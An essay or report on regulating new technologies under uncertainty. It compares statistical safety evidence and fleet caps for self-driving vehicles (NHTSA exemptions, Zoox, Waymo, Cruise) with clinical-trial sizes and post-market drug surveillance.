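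The conditions also have to stay the same. One test car cannot sample every region where a future fleet will drive, and a summer of driving is a poor guide to winter. Averages can hide the problem. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of three sites that score 0.88, 0.86 and 0.72 on a performance measure. The average is 0.82, but anyone who used it to justify enlarging the fleet at the third site would be relying on the better results from the other two. The paper recommends reassessing pilot evidence once the full fleet exists and reporting each site separately.

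Some evidence of safe operation in one setting carries over to the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through the winter and must now be shown to be safe in summer, when difficult conditions are rarer. With 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones, though further winter driving added less and less. The same argument would not work for a fleet moving from summer into winter, when difficult conditions are more common.

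The first mishap proves that the system has a dangerous fault, so P drops to zero and the forecast fails. Bishop and colleagues defend this for early operation, when a serious accident would be alarming. But even a car that meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres has a 10 percent chance of having one in its first 10 million, and a 50 percent chance by 70 million. At 50,000 miles per vehicle a year, a fleet of 2,500, the most the US exemption allows, would cover those distances in about 18 days and four months respectively. For a fleet that size, the method therefore works only for the first weeks or months. After that the regulator has to count accidents, and for a while there will be too few for a reliable estimate.

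Regaining confidence after a failure also depends on how much detail the operator recorded. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. Whether the log distinguishes these two errors makes no difference until a failure occurs. In one of their cases, after a single failure, an assessor who knew which kind it was needed about a thousand times as many further clean checks to regain 95 percent confidence as one who knew only that something had failed. If the assessor could not rule out that a good monitor practically never makes that kind of error, no number of clean checks was enough. An analysis meant to be pessimistic can therefore be optimistic because the log is too coarse, so a regulator should specify before the first failure what operators must record.

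### Evidence after a software update

Driving software changes often. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) identified three versions of Waymo's driving system in crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026. Resetting T to zero with each new version would be too strict, but carrying forward all the miles driven on earlier versions would mean assuming that no update ever does harm.

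Zhao and colleagues calculated how many further miles a new version needs, depending on how certain the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 percent certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80 percent about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the old version's 69 million because the assessor had strong prior evidence about the old version but has only a fairly weak comparison for the new one.

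Oddly, their model also implies that, beyond a certain point, more miles without a failure on the old version reduce confidence in the new one, because the better the old version looks, the harder it is to match. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, removed this effect with the stronger assumption that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. That assumption is reasonable if, say, the developer has added an independent monitor that can stop the car, but much less so if the update is meant to make the car faster or smoother.

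Under that assumption, miles driven by the old version always help, but only up to a limit. Until the new version has driven, guaranteed confidence in it cannot exceed the confidence that the change did no harm. If engineers are 95 percent sure that an update did no harm, even a billion miles on the old version cannot support more than 95 percent confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) likewise found in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* that old evidence can help substantially, especially while the new version has little experience of its own.

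In practice, it is hard to judge how each update affects earlier safety evidence. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls for methods that identify which evidence a change affects, so that developers can regather only that evidence. Researchers have not yet developed these methods. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant updates.

### Deploying while doubt remains

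Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, begin with the problem that developers cannot justify deployment with high confidence because too much is uncertain, yet "the only way to resolve uncertainty is to deploy". They imagine a developer with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of test driving. A kind of event that happens once in 100 million miles has about a 37 percent chance of being absent even from the road data. If there are 50 such kinds, about 18 will be missing, and simulation cannot help much with them because nobody knew to simulate them. A fleet will meet one of those 18 every five or six million miles.

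Koopman and Wagner would therefore let a developer deploy with a reasonable expectation of safety rather than high confidence in it, an approach they call positive trust balance. The developer must first do all feasible testing, simulation and analysis, and must follow established engineering standards even though good practice for machine learning is still developing. Once the cars are on the road, the developer must track near misses and other early warnings and correct their causes before crashes accumulate. The approach depends on a strong safety culture, and Koopman and Wagner specifically rule out releasing a poor product on the promise that updates will fix it.

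I find no numerical limit on doubt in this bargain, and a regulator cannot easily measure a company's safety culture from outside.

The confidence horizon can supply such a number, but relying on it conflicts with fixing the software promptly after near misses. Each fix changes the software, so the earlier clean record counts toward the next enlargement only as far as the developer can show that the fix did no harm. Bishop and colleagues caution that repairs to a machine-learning system may not steadily improve it and could make its failure rate rise and fall.

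## Caps on the number of self-driving vehicles

US federal law sets no limit on how many self-driving cars a company may run. The cap of 2,500 a year applies to vehicles that need an exemption because they don't meet a federal safety standard, and those standards mostly concern hardware such as brakes, mirrors, lamps and glass. A company that installs its driving software in an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, needs no exemption and can run as many cars as states allow. Waymo grew this way. Zoox's car has neither a steering wheel nor pedals, so Zoox needed federal approval to deploy it commercially, as Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explains.

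### The federal exemption

The cap comes from section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code, which NHTSA applies through a regulation called Part 555. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists the four grounds on which a manufacturer may apply:

1. Compliance would cause the manufacturer serious economic hardship, although it has tried in good faith to comply.
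2. The exemption would help it develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
3. The exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle without making that vehicle unreasonably less safe.
4. Compliance would stop it from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as a compliant one.

Makers of self-driving vehicles have usually relied on the last three grounds. Exemptions on those grounds cover at most 2,500 sales in any 12 months and last no more than two years. A hardship exemption can last three years, but only manufacturers that produce no more than 10,000 vehicles a year are eligible. Before granting any exemption, NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments, and find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law.

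Zoox applied on the ground of equal overall safety. That test compares the exempt vehicle with a compliant one and leaves out how well the software drives. NHTSA can ask, for example, whether a car without a brake pedal stops in as short a distance as a car with one. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency noted in its Zoox decision that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the driver, and that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption.

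NHTSA has much more freedom over the conditions it attaches. The statute allows any terms the agency considers appropriate, as NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026) points out. The cars will still be on the road after the two years are over, so it matters that these terms may last for the vehicles' whole useful life, as the same document notes. Carrier Management reported that Zoox may not sell its vehicles to the public, must keep all its remote operators in the United States and must publish maps of where the cars are running. These terms are in addition to the extra reports on crashes and inappropriate stops.

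The cap therefore poorly matches the main uncertainty about self-driving cars. It restricts vehicles for lacking pedals, while companies could deploy the same software in cars with pedals without any federal limit. There is some reason to treat the two differently, since a police officer can drive away a stalled Waymo but not a stalled Zoox. Still, I doubt that anyone designing a limit on driving software from scratch would base it on whether the car has a steering wheel.

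### From Nuro to Zoox

Few companies have obtained an exemption for a self-driving vehicle, and none has come close to using its full allowance. NHTSA granted the first in February 2020 to Nuro, which made small delivery vehicles with no room for people. The exemption, granted on the low-emission ground, let Nuro omit mirrors and a windshield from up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Nuro built only a small number of them and later turned to supplying its software for other companies' vehicles.

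General Motors petitioned NHTSA in January 2018 to allow a version of its Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel. NHTSA took more than a year to ask for public comment, and GM withdrew the petition in 2020 in favour of the Origin, a purpose-built shuttle for its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise. GM petitioned for the Origin in 2022 and withdrew in 2024, after shelving the vehicle. Ford applied in 2021 and withdrew in 2023, by which time Argo AI, the company developing its driving software, had closed. NHTSA never decided any of the three petitions. The wait limited GM and Ford more than the 2,500-vehicle cap did, although both also had business reasons for withdrawing.

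Zoox at first tried to operate without an exemption. In 2022 it certified that its car met the federal standards, and NHTSA investigated that claim. The dispute led to a demonstration exemption in August 2025 under a different section of the law, 30114. Claims Journal (2025) reported that every Zoox robotaxi on public roads was then operating under that exemption.

The demonstration exemption works differently from the commercial one that followed. Section 30114 covers research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, shows and displays. It has no 2,500-vehicle ceiling, but NHTSA's letter to Zoox applies only to the individual vehicles listed in an appendix. The agency can also grant these exemptions by letter, without the public comment that section 30113 requires. It issued them for more than 460 imported self-driving vehicles between 2016 and 2025, and opened the program to American-built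 ones in April 2025.

Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, about two weeks after it received the demonstration exemption. Zoox had 105 vehicles when the grant took effect on 31 July 2026. The cap could matter later, since the company plans for its California factory to eventually make 10,000 robotaxis a year.

Tesla has now taken the route that Zoox abandoned. It certified its Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, as compliant with every applicable standard. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a few of them, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on the argument that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. If that argument succeeds, Tesla will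 not need an exemption, so the cap will not apply to it. Other manufacturers could then make the same argument.

### Faster exemptions and new design standards

When NHTSA announced a faster procedure in June 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said, "The Part 555 exemption process has been rightly criticized for taking years." Until then, the agency had tried to write one fixed set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life. This was slow because the technology changes every few months, and officials had to anticipate what the software might be able to do years later.

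Under the new procedure, the grant includes a permanent condition that keeps the vehicles under oversight, and a separate operational authorization sets out what they may do for now. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the grant and can change its terms by public letter if the manufacturer asks to operate more widely or a safety problem appears. The agency can therefore focus its first review on what the vehicles can do today. This fits the idea of expanding in steps as the vehicles build a clean safety record, though NHTSA cannot use an authorization to allow more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

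The agency also published guidance on what applicants should submit, to reduce long exchanges of follow-up questions. In July 2026 it added a rule that lets vehicles built before an exemption qualify for it, so Zoox can put its existing demonstration fleet into paid service. Zoox's commercial application took about eleven months, against roughly sixteen for Nuro's, but this is a modest improvement and rests on a single case.

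Changes to the design standards may matter more. In 2026 NHTSA proposed amendments on gear displays, windshield wiping and defrosting, tire placards and brakes, and announced further ones on lighting, mirrors, sun visors and warning labels, among others. NHTSA has proposed or intends to update seven of the eight standards from which Zoox has an exemption, all but the one for window glass. The existing standards stay in force until the agency finishes (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026).

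A standard for the driving itself will probably take longer. NHTSA began that rulemaking in March 2026, and Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration. US law requires such a standard to be objective, with tests that manufacturers can run themselves. A standard like that is much easier to write for brakes than for judgement at a busy junction. In June 2026, the United States also voted for a United Nations regulation that instead requires a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring after deployment.

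If the design standards change first and exemptions become unnecessary, the conditions attached to exemptions will disappear too. NHTSA would still have its crash-reporting order and could still investigate and seek recalls. But it would lose the power to stop a fleet from operating by withdrawing an exemption, possibly years before any standard for driving performance exists.

### Attempts to raise the cap

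Congress has considered raising the limit several times. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have allowed each manufacturer 25,000 exempt vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. A Senate committee approved the AV START Act, which had lower limits of 15,000, 40,000 and 80,000. The full Senate never voted on it, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended. Both would have raised the limit on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the first vehicles performed.

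The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would raise the cap from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, 90,000 of them would drive 4.5 billion miles. If they were only as safe as the average human driver, about 76 of them would be in fatal crashes each year, compared with about two in a fleet of 2,500.

The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, written in the summer of 2026, reported that a House committee had left the bill out of the surface transportation package it approved that spring. The package covers self-driving trucks, but Eno thought a separate bill for passenger vehicles was unlikely to pass in the current session. The limit therefore remains 2,500, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

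The bill would also override state and local laws that prohibit self-driving passenger vehicles. That could matter more than the higher cap to companies whose cars have ordinary controls, since only states and cities limit the number of those cars.

### California, New York and Europe

The best-known case of a regulator shrinking a robotaxi fleet is in California, where two agencies regulate self-driving vehicles. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing with a driver, then for testing without one, and then for deployment. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

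Eight days later, after a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. This was formally a request, though people often describe it as an order. Cruise accepted it, but the DMV could have suspended its permits if it had refused. The reduction was to last until the DMV finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action.

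The investigation was still open on 2 October, when a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the vehicles were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide within days, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

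Halving the fleet roughly halved the chance that a Cruise car would be in that position on a given night, but it could not change what the car did next. The authorities also had little crash data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) counted about 750,000 driverless miles in Cruise's reports to the utilities commission. At Waymo's benchmark rate for San Francisco, human drivers would have had about five injury crashes over that distance, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the rate. The DMV acted on individual incidents, which were probably the only basis it had.

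California still issues permits in stages. It updated its rules in April 2026, adding new requirements on data and emergency response and a way for self-driving trucks to get permits. The DMV now also has a formal power to restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where and when it drives, without suspending the permit. The 2023 request had much the same effect.

New York City's first permit, which Waymo received in August 2025, was far smaller, covering eight cars with a trained specialist behind the wheel. If each car drove 50,000 miles in a year, together they would cover 400,000 miles. Human drivers would average less than half an injury crash over that distance at the national rate. Because a person was supervising, the result would also be weak evidence about driverless operation. A city can use a permit like this to learn how the cars handle its streets, but not to measure their safety.

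The European Union's limit comes closest to a cap on automation itself. When the EU adopted technical rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, it allowed approval only for small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 of each type a year. The rules also covered vehicles that a human can drive, so manufacturers could not avoid the limit by fitting a steering wheel. In addition to limiting numbers, European authorities examine the driving system and approve each vehicle type before it goes on sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

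### What deployed fleets have shown

Almost everything known about the crash rates of driverless fleets comes from Waymo, which did not need a federal exemption. A peer-reviewed study by company researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark. The largest difference was at intersections, where they had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent than the benchmark.

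In a later company study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's driving over 127 million miles through September 2025 with human driving in the same places and at the same hours. They calculated that human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, because robotaxis work a lot of late nights in dense districts, where people crash more. Against that benchmark, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Comparisons that ignore the time of day have therefore probably understated Waymo's advantage.

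The independent study of about 50 million miles came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each crash report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. Based on that count, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is roughly 60 to 76 percent. The result supports Waymo's own research, although Waymo supplied the mileage.

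The results for individual cities are harder to interpret. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, with a 4 percent increase in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo's count of injury crashes, however, shows its largest reduction, 90 percent, in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If San Francisco's drivers and police record fewer minor crashes than those elsewhere, human drivers there will look safer than they are. A city regulator would have to resolve this discrepancy before using local results to set a cap.

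Another criticism is that driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers several operators, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with nobody inside. Somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes it compared, against 66 percent of the crashes involving human drivers. For occupied robotaxis alone, the injury share was 44 percent, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Fewer injuries are still a good outcome, but the reduction that comes from empty cars isn't evidence of better driving.

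The operators also write the accounts of their own crashes. In the same study, the point of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model reading the operators' narratives identified only 7 of them. Researchers who rely on the narratives may therefore put too much of the blame on other drivers. Waymo's main results depend less on these accounts because they include its crashes regardless of who was at fault.

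Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The cities in Waymo's comparison get little or no snow, and its benchmark excludes freeways. These studies count crashes, so they would miss other harms, such as an ambulance delayed by a stalled robotaxi. In July 2026 Morrison wrote to the industry about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. The large reduction in injury crashes is still plausible, but these limits make it harder to apply the result to other places, and it isn't evidence about other companies' software.

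### How much of this a capped fleet could have produced

A full fleet of 2,500 vehicles could have produced most of this evidence fairly quickly. The table assumes 50,000 miles per vehicle a year and includes Zoox's actual fleet of 105 for comparison.

| Study | Driverless miles | Crashes compared with human drivers (95% interval) | Time for 2,500 vehicles | Time for 105 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
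| IIHS | about 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes (roughly 60–76%) | 5 months | 10 years |
| Waymo, by crash type | 56.7 million | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (87–99%) | 5 months | 11 years |
| Waymo, by time of day | 127 million | 82% fewer injury crashes (77–88%); 86% fewer airbag crashes (80–93%); 90% fewer serious-injury crashes (78–100%) | 12 months | 24 years |

A manufacturer that started with no vehicles and sold its allowance at an even pace would reach 56.7 million miles after about 11 months and 127 million after about 17. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and did not reach 56.7 million miles until January 2025, so the federal cap, had it applied, would not have been the main obstacle to learning how safe the cars were. Waymo has since outgrown the cap. Early in 2026 it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, compared with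 the roughly 2.4 million that 2,500 vehicles would drive.

For Zoox, the number of cars it can build and operate matters far more now. Its 105 vehicles would cover about 5 million miles in a year. Over that distance, human drivers on streets like Waymo's would have about 20 injury crashes, but only about one with a serious injury. Twenty crashes are enough to detect a rate twice or half as high, so Zoox could show within a year or so whether its cars cause many more injury crashes than people do.

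Anyone outside the company would also need to know how far the cars had driven. NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives, but its reporting order does not require companies to report mileage. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. Waymo releases its mileage voluntarily. The conditions announced for Zoox's exemption include public maps but no public mileage figures, even though the exemption's cap is supposed to allow time for learning.

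California did better by requiring Waymo and Cruise, through their permits, to report their driverless miles to the utilities commission. Outside researchers could use those figures to compare crash rates. NHTSA could require the same of Zoox by adding a term to the company's exemption. To require it for cars with ordinary controls, including Waymo's, the agency would have to change its crash-reporting order, which it is already rewriting as a permanent regulation.

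## Medicines: approval on small samples and surveillance afterwards

Medicines regulators limit exposure tightly before approval and usually stop limiting it afterwards. A company tries a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then perhaps a few thousand. After approval, doctors can prescribe it to as many patients as they like, and the number of users can grow more than a hundredfold within a year. *Adverse Reactions and the Community* (Teeling Smith, 1982) describes how the arthritis drug benoxaprofen, sold in Britain as Opren, reached 250,000 patients in its first year. British regulators suspended it in 1982, after doctors reported 61 deaths.

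### From twenty people to a few thousand

Clinical trials have three phases. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Postmarketing Surveillance of Prescription Drugs* (1982), a report for the US Congress, gives typical sizes that have not changed much since. In phase I, between 20 and 80 people take the drug while researchers look for a workable dose and see how the body responds. Phase II tests whether the drug works, usually in 100 to 200 closely watched patients and as many controls. In phase III, between 500 and 3,000 patients take it in clinics and private practices, where conditions are closer to ordinary use. A company needs good results from one phase to justify the next, so the phases work much like a cap that rises in steps.

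The size of the last step depends mainly on how many patients the company needs to show that the drug works. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013) point out in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* that the European Union has no formal minimum. For drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening, regulators have a guideline called E1 from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Under E1, at least 1,000 to 1,500 people should have taken the drug before approval, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year.

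For each of 200 medicines that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010, Duijnhoven and colleagues counted the people who had received at least one dose before approval. The median was 1,708 for ordinary medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) made the same count for 498 medicines approved between 2011 and 2023. The table gives their medians and the E1 minimums. It also shows, based on the rule of three, how common a reaction had to be for the trials to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case.

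| Group | People studied | Reaction likely to appear at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 9,772 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Ordinary medicines | 1,787 | 1 in 600 |
| Medicines with conditional approval | 487 | 1 in 160 |
| Orphan medicines | 333 | 1 in 110 |
| E1 minimum for six months' use | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| E1 minimum for a year's use | 100 | 1 in 33 |

Researchers found a median of 1,480 people for successful British applications in the late 1980s, so the figure for an ordinary medicine has barely changed in more than three decades. But the median for all new medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, probably because more of them are for rare diseases or narrowly defined groups of patients.

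Bouwman and colleagues also report that the share of ordinary long-term medicines below the E1 guideline rose from 20 percent in the earlier period to 46 percent in the later one. Most of the rise seems to come from missing data. They counted 71 medicines as falling short on six-month use, but had no usable figure for 57 of them. Some of the EU's public assessment reports gave only the total patient-years, which isn't enough to work out how many patients took the drug for six months. Among medicines with data, the share with fewer than 300 patients treated for six months rose from about 8 percent to 14 percent. The share with fewer than 1,000 people in total rose from 12 to 16 percent. For a full year's use, about 95 percent of the medicines with data reached the minimum in both periods.

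Even a company that meets the guideline will miss a moderate increase in a common illness. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that a trial needs about 23,500 patients in each arm to detect a doubling of an illness that affects 1 person in 1,000, and about 118,000 for one that affects 1 in 5,000. They give the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as an example. In 2007, researchers pooled its trials and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent. About 36 in 10,000 patients in the control group had a heart attack, so a single trial would have needed some 60,000 patients to detect the increase. No company runs a trial of that size for an ordinary diabetes drug, and a doctor whose diabetic patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the tablets.

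### Approval while the evidence is incomplete

For serious diseases, regulators may accept even less evidence at first. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this through accelerated approval, which has four steps:

1. The company shows that the drug affects a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In cancer, this is often the shrinking of tumours, which doctors can measure long before they know whether patients live longer.
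2. The FDA approves the drug for sale and requires a confirmatory trial, with a deadline for the results.
3. The company runs the trial to find out whether patients benefit.
4. If they do, the FDA converts the approval into an ordinary one. If they don't, or if the company fails to do the trial, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

European conditional approval is similar but doesn't depend on a surrogate. The European Medicines Agency has to judge that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the data so far, that it meets an unmet need, that the company can probably supply the missing data, and that waiting for those data would harm patients more than approving the drug now. The approval lasts one year, and the company has to keep renewing it until it has met binding duties, called specific obligations, such as finishing a trial by a certain date. An American accelerated approval has no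 expiry date, so the FDA has to act to end it.

Drug makers generally welcome these routes because the alternative is to wait. Bouwman and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies and regulators often fall back on conditional approval when the data are too limited for standard approval, although the EU intended companies to plan for it.

*Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) examined 32 uses of drugs that gained accelerated approval between 2009 and 2018. The median number of patients was 164 in the trials that supported approval and 520 in the confirmatory trials. By the rule of three, a trial of 520 patients is large enough to detect a reaction that affects about 1 in 170. A confirmatory trial may therefore establish whether a drug works but miss rarer harms that emerge in ordinary use. Even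 the benefit may remain uncertain, since the confirmatory trials for 19 of the 32 uses had another surrogate measure as their main outcome.

The FDA's deadlines for the confirmatory trials fell a median of 50 months after approval. Wallach and colleagues consider this hard to justify, because the trials followed patients for a median of only 17 months. But that figure excludes recruitment. The trials took a median of 44 months from start to completion, so 50 months looks less generous for a company that starts its trial after approval. About half of the trials were already under way at approval, though, and those companies needed less time.

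Many companies also miss their deadlines. In September 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval since 1992 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. In 35 of those, at least one trial was past its original completion date, and the worst was almost 12 years late. Sales can also continue for years after a confirmatory trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found in 2019 that it did not work, and the FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020. The company objected, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

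In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. By the date of approval, the FDA must set the trial's conditions, which can include enrolment targets, and companies must report on progress every six months. A company that doesn't pursue its trial with due diligence breaks the law, and the FDA now has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The rule about starting early probably matters most, because once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get something else.

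### Sales without a ceiling

Sales normally stay uncapped during these years of waiting. The approval covers a particular disease, and sometimes only patients for whom other treatments have failed, but no American or European rule requires the first 5,000 patients to do well before the next 5,000 may start. Several COVID-19 vaccines had conditional approval in the EU when hundreds of millions of people received them, although their makers had tested them on far more people than usual, a median of 18,904.

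Under the humanitarian device exemption, the FDA can approve a medical device for a disease or condition that affects no more than 8,000 people in the United States each year. The maker has to show that the device poses no unreasonable risk and that the probable benefit outweighs the risk of harm, but it does not have to prove that the device works. Makers of some of these devices, mainly ones for children, may sell them at a profit until they reach the annual distribution number, which is the number of devices needed to treat 8,000 people. After that, they can keep supplying the device but not at a profit.

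Congress wanted devices built for markets too small to cover the cost of large trials, and this limit keeps companies from using the easier route for a mass market. It has little to do with learning about safety. Congress raised it from 4,000 to 8,000 in 2016. If doctors followed 8,000 patients carefully, they would probably see any reaction that affects more than about 1 in 2,700 patients, but most of these devices reach far fewer than 8,000 people.

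### Watching a medicine on sale

Because sales are not capped, regulators depend on surveillance. The oldest method is spontaneous reporting, in which regulators wait for doctors, patients and companies to report suspected reactions. Britain has collected such reports on "yellow cards" since 1964. The method covers every user of every drug and costs little, and it works best for unusual events that doctors seldom see otherwise. But regulators cannot use it to calculate how often a reaction occurs, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 percent.

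Reporting also depends on what doctors already suspect. In a House of Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1983), a speaker said that doctors had reported 28 deaths linked with benoxaprofen in the 18 months to March 1982. In the next four months, after publicity about the drug, they reported 33, so the monthly rate rose about fivefold. The number of patients who had ever taken the drug had only doubled since the end of its first year, so most of the increase must have come from doctors who had begun to look for a link.

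Regulators have tried reminding doctors to report suspected side effects. In 1976, British officials put a slip of yellow paper into prescription pads, and the Office of Technology Assessment describes a large and lasting increase in reports. The EU now prints an inverted black triangle in the product information of medicines under "additional monitoring", which include new substances, medicines with conditional approval and medicines whose makers must carry out a safety study.

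*Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) compared monthly reports of adverse reactions to 11 substances in the year before and the year after each joined the list, adjusting for changes in how many people used it. Reports did not jump for any substance, but they rose gradually for two of the five new medicines, by 10 percent a month for a hepatitis drug and 13 percent a month for Xgeva, which protects the bones of cancer patients. Xgeva's active substance is also sold for osteoporosis under another name, without a triangle. Reports for that product did not change, which suggests that the triangle had some effect on reporting for Xgeva. Among the six medicines listed because of a required safety study, reports stayed level for three and fell for three.

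The result is discouraging, but the study could not test the most important case, new medicines that carry the triangle from their first day on sale, as most now do. Segec and colleagues needed a year of earlier reports for comparison, so they had to use medicines that had been on sale for at least a year before joining the list. Packs already in pharmacies also kept their old leaflets, so many patients and doctors may not have seen the symbol until months later.

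Other methods depend less on anyone's suspicion. A registry enrols patients who take a certain drug, or who have a certain disease, and records what happens to them. In a cohort study, researchers follow users and similar non-users and compare how often they fall ill. A case-control study starts with people who have the illness and checks whether they took the drug more often than people who don't have it. This requires far fewer people, but researchers must already suspect a link. Researchers can now do much of this work with insurance claims and electronic health records, and the FDA's Sentinel system was built to search such records for millions of patients. These databases offer the best chance of detecting harms like rosiglitazone's, where a drug makes a common illness more frequent. Their main weakness is that patients who get a new drug often differ from those who don't, for instance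 by being sicker, and the records may not show how they differ.

Regulators can also restrict distribution. The FDA had no power to do this when the Office of Technology Assessment wrote its report in 1982, so it mostly had to choose between leaving a drug on the market and trying to remove it. Today it can require special training, tests or registration. Thalidomide, which caused severe deformities in thousands of babies around 1960, is now sold in the United States under such restrictions. Only certified doctors and pharmacies can supply it, and women who could become pregnant need regular pregnancy tests. These rules reduce the harm per patient but don't limit the number of patients.

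### What surveillance has found

In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026), Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues followed all 52 new cancer drugs that gained accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025, the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of them. It added warnings or precautions for 33 and a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, for six. Two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval.

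Doctors prescribed most of these drugs for a year or more before the FDA added a warning. This delay is unsurprising given how small the trials behind accelerated approval are. But a warning appears only after somebody has noticed the harm and the FDA has acted, so the same 36 drugs are also evidence that surveillance works. A drug with no later warnings may be safe or may have harms that nobody has found.

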